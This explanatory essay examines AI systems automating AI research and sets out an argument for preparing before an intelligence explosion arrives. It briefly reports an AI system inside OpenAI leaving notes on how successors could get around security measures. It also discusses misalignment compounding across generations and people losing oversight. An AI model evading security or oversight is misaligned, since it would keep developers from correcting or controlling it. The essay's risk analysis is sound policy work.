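# The case for preparing for AI that builds AI

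## What it means for AI to build AI

Developing the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude is a long research process that includes gathering the text a model learns from, writing the code that trains it, testing which changes help, and deciding what to try next. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share, so each generation of models helps build the next.

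AI research automation means any use of AI to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems, from helping with a bug to doing the entire job. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) includes collecting data, inventing training methods and even designing chips in that work, but excludes AI's uses in fields such as drug discovery. The report came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025.

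Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea, in which AI systems design and build better successors, which in turn build better ones. This might lead to an intelligence explosion, a compounding acceleration of AI capabilities driven by AI systems doing AI research. Automation doesn't have to become recursive, and a recursive process could improve AI somewhat and then stop, without causing an explosion.

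### From a 1965 argument to company targets

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this one "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided, in a part people quote less often, that it is "docile enough" to explain how people can stay in control of it.

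The abstract of Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it would probably arrive within the twentieth century, according to the longer quotation in *Technological Singularity*, an essay on the same idea.

For decades, the idea of AI building AI remained speculative and slightly embarrassing. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recalls that when he sat down next to a stranger at an AI meeting in 2017, the stranger opened by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics at that meeting mostly avoided such talk because earlier overpromising had given their field a bad name.

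In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In early November OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described in *When AI builds itself* how it was handing over more and more of its development work to AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built the intern-level assistant on schedule.

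Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that investors gave the start-up Recursive Superintelligence more than $650 million within a few months. The company wants to build an AI that poses and solves its own research questions.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes people at everything. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level in existence. They started instead with software that took over writing short snippets of code and then moved on to larger jobs. So it is useful to ask which jobs any given system can take over.

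### Four kinds of research work

Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder with four rungs, roughly in order of how hard each looks to automate.

Engineering is the lowest level of the work. It consists of writing and debugging code, making programs run faster, and keeping large clusters of chips working. In an example from Anthropic, training jobs began failing by the tens of thousands after a routine software upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, traced the failures to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same job would take a person two to three days.

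The next step is running experiments toward a goal that someone else has set. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, its staff give the model code that trains a small AI system and ask for the fastest version that still passes the original tests of correctness. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. It can be inventive in how it speeds up the code, but it doesn't decide what counts as success.

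Proposing ideas is the third kind of work. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of agents (AI systems that repeatedly act and check the result) worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents came up with hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They did better than two human researchers had, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

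People still chose that problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Both are part of the fourth kind of work, setting direction, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust, when to abandon an approach and how to divide computing power among rival projects. Anthropic gives the example of deciding what a team should build next quarter. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its researchers' coding agents produce.

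The rungs overlap. Toner and colleagues point out that designing a large software system can be harder for a person than running a simple experiment. But the ladder does show that AI could do an enormous amount of AI research without doing all of it.

### Partial and full automation

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, breaks the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks and grades each from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. At grade 2 the AI assists, while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At grade 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At grade 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At grade 5 it does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

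Partial automation covers nearly all of that scale, as well as the case where AI does some tasks alone and can't do others at all. Full automation means AI systems run the whole research process.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports the figure with the company's explanation of it, which matches Epoch AI's description of grade 4 almost word for word and also includes human supervision.

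OpenAI's two milestones also fall short of full automation. Its "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the "researcher" planned for 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That would be much closer to full automation, but OpenAI says it wants the researcher to work under human supervision, so people would still have a role even if it succeeds in 2028.

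A task list is an imperfect measure of automation. Epoch AI concedes that AI systems might not need to do everything human researchers do, such as writing memos to each other, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research. Full automation could therefore arrive while some tasks on the list are still not automated at all.

### Self-improvement that isn't recursive

Much existing software already "improves itself" in some sense, but most of it has little to do with Good's argument. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complain that terms like "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" lump together very different ambitions.

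The most modest version is a model that revises its own answers by criticising a draft and writing a better one. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, don't change, so the improvement is lost when the session ends. Revision doesn't always work. Chen and colleagues cite an influential result that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

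A program that rewrites its own code goes further than one that revises an answer, because the changes last. The model in any agent runs inside what engineers call a harness: the instructions, tools, memory and ordinary code that let a text predictor carry out a job. An agent can edit its harness. The Gödel Agent reads and rewrites its own code as it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes changes to itself, tests each version on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of the results. But the model inside the harness stays the same. Recursive self-improvement, in the sense that worries people, would involve training a new and better model.

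Chen and colleagues instead base their main distinction on whether the test of improvement stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external test. Open-ended self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery by which it improves, with no fixed external standard. Improvement can be recursive but still bounded, since a company could in principle have AI build generation after generation of successors and grade them all on the same set of tests. The distinction matters because a system that can rewrite its own test can keep raising its scores without getting better at anything people wanted.

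Nearly all the papers in the survey study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and a person checking the outcome. This is only partly reassuring, because the most advanced work happens inside the frontier developers, and Chen and colleagues could see only what those companies publish.

### Four test cases

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. According to ABC News, some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the stricter definition. So one person can say that a laboratory has been doing it for years and another that it hasn't started, and each can be correct under their own definition.

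When an engineer at a frontier developer asks a coding assistant for a function that loads training data, then reviews and uses the result, that is an ordinary example of AI research automation. The same assistant doing similar work for a bank is not, because no AI system gets better. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that using one generation of models to write code for the next is already a kind of recursive self-improvement. That standard seems too loose, since a faster compiler would probably meet it too. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, gave Schlak two reasons for withholding the label: people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and the AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

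The second case is an experiment that Conitzer ran as an ordinary user of a commercial AI system. Conitzer asked the system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its environment. One prompt, with no real detail on how to proceed, was enough for the system to do the whole job. When Conitzer asked for improvements, the system tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. This was a case of AI building AI because no human took part in any of the intermediate steps.

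The trial still wasn't recursive self-improvement, because the new system was far weaker than the one that built it and couldn't have built anything itself. Conitzer attributes this largely to scale, since an ordinary user gets very little computing power and developers have vastly more. The trial does show that today's systems can carry out the routine steps without help. But a single informal trial can't show that they would find the new ideas a better successor might need, and Conitzer doesn't claim it does.

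Suppose a system designs and trains a successor more capable than itself, the successor does the same, and people approve every step. This may not count under Anthropic's strict definition, because it isn't fully autonomous. It does count under the definition at the start of this section, because better systems are building better systems, even though people can veto each step. The broader definition is more useful here because a human veto can be a strong check or almost no check at all. Conitzer worries that people would lose track of what was going on and let the process continue because the AI argued that it was safe. The comparison is with a judge in a bail hearing, who might never overrule an opaque program that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program on familiar ground, engineers may not do much better when a superhuman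 system argues for building an even more capable one.

Conitzer also mentions a variant in which people's only remaining role is to supply hardware. They would be indispensable but would have very little control over what got built.

The last case is the closed loop, in which AI systems propose changes, test them, apply them and train the next model without human involvement. Every definition includes this case, but nobody has reported achieving it. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 essay, "We are not there yet," and Schlak wrote in July that no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself. Even if a closed loop existed, its progress might slow down rather than speed up. Conitzer notes that anyone can start a so-called self-improvement process that goes nowhere.

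### Internal deployment and misalignment

Outsiders can't tell how far this has gone just by trying the products on sale, because developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them. A developer's use of a model inside the company is called internal deployment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is an example. Buntz (2026) reported on 8 April, in *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, that the company was not planning to release the model publicly. In March, Anthropic had already polled 130 people on its research teams about how much more they got done with a preview version. Toner and colleagues expect the gap between internal use and public release to grow if research automation becomes a competitive advantage, because a company would then have a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer.

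Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. "Aims" doesn't imply feelings or ill will. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that whether AI will hate people is the wrong question, because a system selects actions that help it complete its task, and the objective it has learned can differ from the one its designers intended. Chen and colleagues describe a small, harmless instance in models that handle both pictures and text. Training these models partly on a reward for consistent answers can make their answers more consistent while they make too little use of the pictures.

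Developers who spot a fault in a single model can go back and fix its training. This gets harder if the faulty model is also helping to build the next one. Schlak relays a Reuters report, based on several sources, that an AI system inside OpenAI had left notes describing how future versions could get around the company's security measures. Anthropic thinks that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also thinks that well-aligned models could instead find solutions that human researchers have missed, and it counts this among the things it is least certain about.

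## The argument for preparing in advance

Nobody knows yet which of these outcomes is more likely, and some researchers think governments and developers should prepare before they find out. They make the case in different ways, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Highly automated AI research that sharply speeds up progress is possible within years.
2. Its effects could be extreme and hard to reverse.
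3. It could outrun institutions and show few outward signs.
4. Existing incentives do not reliably produce a good outcome.
5. Useful preparation exists at modest cost.

If all five are true, people should start some of that preparation now instead of leaving the outcome to chance.

The argument is fairly modest. Its first premise is only about what is possible, so someone who puts the chance of rapid acceleration at one in ten can accept it, and its conclusion doesn't require anyone to stop building AI. How much preparation a one-in-ten chance justifies is a separate question about decision rules. But the argument needs every premise. Preparing would be pointless if no preparation worked, however great the danger, and governments could leave companies alone if their ordinary incentives already led to good outcomes.

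### What it means to leave it to chance

Without preparation, rapid acceleration in AI progress would arrive before anyone has settled what counts as a warning, who has to act on it and what they can do. A good outcome would still be possible, but it would depend on luck, including which company gets there first, who runs it and whether its newest model is well aligned.

People who favour waiting for evidence, trusting the market or deferring the problem to later AI may do little today, but it is unfair to accuse them of leaving things to chance if they have reasons. Someone who is waiting for evidence can name the evidence that would change their mind, has a way to detect it, and expects to have time to act afterwards. Someone who trusts the market believes customers and investors will punish a reckless developer before it does serious harm. Someone who defers the problem expects later AI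 systems to solve it better than people can now.

Each of these strategies rests on a claim that could be false, and following one without checking its claim leaves things to chance. For example, a government might announce that it is waiting for evidence about internal deployment but have no right to see that evidence and no plan for using it.

### Two routes to harm

The Georgetown workshop of July 2025 brought together people who disagree about much of this. Staff of frontier developers spent a day and a half behind closed doors arguing with officials, academics and people from civil society. One participant was Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain. Another was the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society much more slowly.

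Toner and colleagues' January 2026 report on the workshop describes two ways automating AI research could do harm. The first is that people would oversee less of the research. They already struggle to understand what today's models produce. Automating more of the work would leave fewer results that a person could read and less time to read them, so a company would find it harder to notice a dangerous fault in its own systems. A misaligned system, or a person who had deliberately given a system harmful aims, might even use the research process for their own purposes.

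If capabilities improve faster, researchers, executives, officials and the public would also have less time to notice and respond to a new danger, such as a model that makes it easier to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons. A wider gap between internal and public models would give the leading companies more power and leave outsiders less able to help.

These harms can occur separately. A company could automate nearly all of its research and end up with systems that nobody there understands, even if progress levels off. So someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely still has a reason to worry about oversight.

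The participants differed widely on how likely the extreme scenarios were, but they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now. This agreement carries some weight because the participants included people from both camps. It is also limited, because saying that something is possible is a weak claim and "preparation" can mean almost anything. The participants did not settle on strong policy recommendations.

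### The charge of hype

An obvious reason to doubt the first premise is that much of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Toner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investors. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a more radical objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was marketing from the start. The researchers who coined it for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956 needed a name for a set of unrelated problems, including "self-improvement" by machines, that they wanted a funder to support.

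Bender's complaint is fair against people who talk as though a single technology folds proteins, plays chess and writes essays. But the first premise doesn't depend on the term "AI", because it is about whether particular programs can write training code, run experiments and choose the next ones, which outsiders can check.

According to Toner and colleagues, private conversations confirmed that the heavy use of AI inside these companies is "not merely marketing hype". One successful machine learning researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. This is only an anecdote, and the speedup depends heavily on choosing the tasks well.

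METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger support. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it unusual access. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

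Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. A sceptic would expect a company selling shares to say this. But Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reads METR's report as evidence that the company has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

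The claim that AI companies are exaggerating is also a weak argument against preparing. If they are, a government that can inspect their work will find out, and such inspection is one of the measures that advocates of preparing want.

### A century in a decade

To support the second premise, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

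If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster, but people don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second version, in which technology develops at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Speed alone doesn't make a mistake permanent. The argument's clearest example of a permanent mistake is allowing a small group to use AI to seize control of a country. Nobody could later use a more powerful AI system to restore the old balance of power, because the group would control that system too.

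The thought experiment shows what a tenfold speed-up would be like, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Kapoor is among those who doubt that faster AI research would change the outside world at anything like that rate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative but still normal in the sense they intend.

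This is a strong objection to the idea that a hundred years of new medicines, factories and weapons could arrive in ten. It applies less to the harms the workshop discussed. A developer doesn't need a clinical trial before it lets a new model rewrite its training code, so people could lose oversight inside the company even if everyone else changes slowly. And if organisations are slow to change, so are the legislatures and regulators that would have to respond, which is what the third premise claims.

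Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously. They want early warnings of it and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote. Their main disagreement with many people who fear an intelligence explosion is over what to prepare. They think some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and so concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues would put much more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence.

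### A law that takes 18 months

Suppose a legislature starts work today on a law about automated AI research and needs 18 months to draft it, pass it and bring it into force. How far will AI have advanced by then?

One way to estimate this is with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that METR published in November, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times in the eighteen months before the law arrived, making them about 32 times as long.

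The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, or a little over three working days. Thirty-two times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. So lawmakers who planned for systems that could do three-day jobs would be regulating systems that could do five-month projects.

If a law takes T months to come into force and the time horizon doubles every d months, the time horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime. Because T is in the exponent, shortening the delay greatly reduces this factor. A legislature that had already drafted a bill and could bring it into force in six months would face time horizons only about three times as long as today's.

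There are good reasons not to take the 32 literally. One is that the doubling time is uncertain. METR (2026) noted in January that its original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the law would be late by a factor of about six instead of 32. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes, and as of January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

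The uncertainty in these human times may matter less than it seems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the law, an error that shifts every horizon by the same factor would not change the factor of 32, which depends only on the rate of growth. But a 10% change in the doubling time of 3.6 months would give a factor anywhere from about 23 to 47. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which nobody outside METR can test.

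Another problem is that the same multiple may not mean the same amount of progress. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was steadier outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, but nobody can be sure that it holds for projects lasting months.

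The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. METR's trend comes largely from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and when METR tried tasks that call for judgement, the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

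Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with figures on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-world horizons were growing as fast as METR's, real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months, and the law in the example would come into force just as AI reached the benchmark's current level in real work. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the lawmakers have much more time. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures.

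Extrapolation can also be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from a harder set of tasks, so it isn't a fair test of either the forecast or the retraction.

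Even if the extrapolation were perfect, the law could still be useful. The time horizon measures the length of a task, and longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous. A law that set special rules for systems with a three-day horizon would be badly out of date by the time it took effect, but one that required developers to report on their internal deployments would apply just as well to systems with a five-month horizon.

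### Acceleration behind closed doors

Lawmakers can't begin to respond until they know that something is happening. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside a company. Hardly anyone outside notices until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world, with a sudden and very large impact.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so the acceleration itself is public. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable, and other companies probably share it. Because of the redactions, though, readers have to trust METR on much of the case, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several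 plausible interpretations.

Automated AI research might take time to affect the outside world. A system that excels at AI research may still need large amounts of data, or slow trial and error, before it can do much in manufacturing or medicine. Toner and colleagues point out that this delay could leave time for a response. But governments could use that time only if someone told them it had begun.

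### What customers can and can't punish

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models, so companies will compete to build them. This pressure is real, but it applies only to models on sale. Customers can't boycott a model that a company uses only for its own research, and they may not know that it exists. Many of the people a dangerous model could hurt would never have been customers.

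Competition also pushes companies to automate. Toner and colleagues expect it to drive developers to hand research over to AI as quickly as they can, even if the developers dislike losing oversight.

AI researchers have some power to resist this because companies need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they could act as a bloc and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses agreed red lines. But researchers would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs, which is when this check on the companies would be most needed.

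Developers may still behave well, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access. The fourth premise is only that incentives don't *reliably* produce a good outcome, and it is hard to see what would currently make a less cooperative company do the same.

### The dispute over waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject waiting altogether in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI development might get out of control once AI systems can automate all of AI research, and that this could happen quietly in a laboratory with no earlier disaster to alert people. In their view, humanity is rushing toward a critical level of capability without knowing where it lies. They compare chimpanzees with humans, whose brains are similar in design but about four times as large. Someone who looked only at the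 brains would have had trouble telling which species would one day walk on the moon.

The comparison shows that a threshold can be hard to see from outside, but not that AI has one, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know whether it does. The argument also doesn't indicate how far away a threshold might be. Someone could have used it at any point in the last decade to oppose any further progress, and so far they would have been wrong about how close the threshold was.

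Rules are often better when the people writing them know more, which is a reason to wait. But the case for waiting assumes that evidence will eventually settle how fast AI will progress. Toner and colleagues doubt this, because people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can both explain away evidence against their view. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame clumsy software that engineers would soon fix. If AI takes over more and more research tasks, the person expecting slow progress can reply that those were the easy ones.

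MacAskill and Moorhouse think that by the time anyone is certain an intelligence explosion is coming, it will be too late to prepare. They compare preparing to buying home insurance, which nobody can do once there is smoke in the house. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but insurance makes sense at much lower odds.

Fire insurance is cheap and doesn't stop anyone from cooking, so it is a good comparison for preparations that are also inexpensive and unrestrictive, such as gathering information or drafting emergency plans. It is much less apt for a ban on advanced AI, which would do a lot of harm even if the danger never appeared. Someone can reasonably wait for more evidence before restricting AI research, as long as they don't also wait to build the means of getting that evidence and acting on it.

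### Problems that later AI can't solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse present a cleverer argument for doing little, then dispute it. The argument is that superintelligence will either be badly misaligned, in which case it will take over and nothing else will matter, or be aligned and able to solve the remaining problems. Alignment would then be the only thing to prepare for.

They agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching harder by hand today would gain little. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later. But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For instance, a would-be dictator might need only a moderately capable system and some willing human helpers, and could seize power before anyone had built a superintelligence to consult.

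In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself. Countries are working out norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may determine who later builds armies of drones. Treaties take years to negotiate, and better AI may not speed that up much. Political leaders and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so whoever holds power when AI progress speeds up will probably keep it throughout.

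Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence and one of them thinks it has a 20% chance of winning. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, so it has reason to sign an agreement to share. After the race, the winner has no such reason. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but the winner would also have no obvious reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and hope that AI might help.

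People also have to do some work now if they want help from later AI. Procurement or data privacy rules could keep an official from using the best models in an emergency, however good the models are. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use models that were available to everyone else.

### Early rules that backfire

The fifth premise looks easy to defend if the preparations are worth making anyway. Toner and colleagues recommend better defences against cyberattacks, "break-glass" plans for a sudden jump in capabilities, and preparation for upheaval in the labour market. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Most existing protections cover people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who reports something alarming but legal has little protection. California has begun to change this with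 SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI.

More ambitious measures can do harm. Some people want to merge the most advanced AI work into a single project, so that rival companies no longer have a reason to cut corners on safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this could increase the risk of a few people gaining far too much power. They also think rules on testing and releasing models would probably need international agreement, since otherwise the rules might give an advantage to countries that ignored them.

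Even a requirement to disclose information can backfire. Some workshop participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. A strict legal duty might give the companies' lawyers more say over what to share, and officials could learn less as a result. Legislators might also write currently popular measurements into law and find them useless two years later. Toner and colleagues suggest informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships where possible. These are easier to change than laws, but a company with something to hide can refuse them.

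Experts who agree on the danger may still give opposite advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, among other things, starting an intelligence explosion sooner to make it more manageable. If researchers find better algorithms now, fewer will be left for AI to find later, so progress might be spread over a longer period and never become quite so fast. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably think this brings disaster closer. Whistleblower protections and better cyber defences are much easier to agree on, and would be worth having even if the explosion never came.

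## How much of AI research is already automated

The case for preparing starts from the claim that automated AI research could soon speed up progress sharply. Plenty of evidence now bears on three separate questions: how much of the research AI does, whether AI models are improving faster as a result, and whether the process could sustain itself, with each better system finding the improvements that lead to the next. AI can do far more of the work without speeding up progress, for example if researchers finish their code early and then wait a week for a training run. Progress can also speed up without becoming self-sustaining, since people may still supply the ideas that matter.

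### The code that Claude writes

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits until February 2025, when Anthropic launched a coding agent called Claude Code. The company considers 80% conservative. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they also count scripts and experimental code. Other automatic tools wrote some of the lines that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude.

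The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are an odd measure of progress, since a programmer who solves a problem in ten lines has usually done better than one who needs a hundred. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. In one common model, the Cobb–Douglas function, eight times as much code can mean only twice as much output. If coding makes up a share *a* of research, and the amount of code rises eightfold while reading, thinking and everything else stay the same, total output rises by a factor of 8^*a*. Output therefore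 doubles if coding is a third of the work, and rises by a factor of about 2.8 if it is half.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality seems especially doubtful, because when code takes less effort to produce, people ask for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. According to Anthropic, this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes were useful but didn't save anyone four years of work.

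Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Outside the company, METR reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report and tests whether its fix works. Anthropic's count avoids part of this problem because it includes only merged code. But people there can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes, so the quality check is itself partly automated.

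### Reaching a goal that someone else set

Other evidence comes from tests in which people set the goal and AI does the work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

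The task stays the same, so the comparison between models is fair, and the improvement in a year was very large. The figure of 52 means much less by itself, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains a frontier model.

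Anthropic gave AI agents more freedom in an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, letting them choose their own hypotheses. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power and 800 hours of combined working time. That is about ten times the 80 hours that two people would work in a forty-hour week. The extra time doesn't make the result unimpressive, since agents can work in parallel and a company can easily run more of them, but it does make the result a poor measure of how good each agent is compared with a person.

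### Choosing the next step

People still outperform AI most clearly at choosing what to do, which is harder to test because research decisions rarely have a known right answer. Anthropic tried to test it using its own records. It looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

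The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so these results don't show that Claude has better research judgement than the company's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

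Some rough arithmetic shows how much the selection matters. Suppose every research decision resembles one of these two sets, and a fraction *p* of them are detours. The model then wins 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of the time, which is more than half only if *p* is above about 0.68. So the model would make better decisions overall only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely at a successful company.

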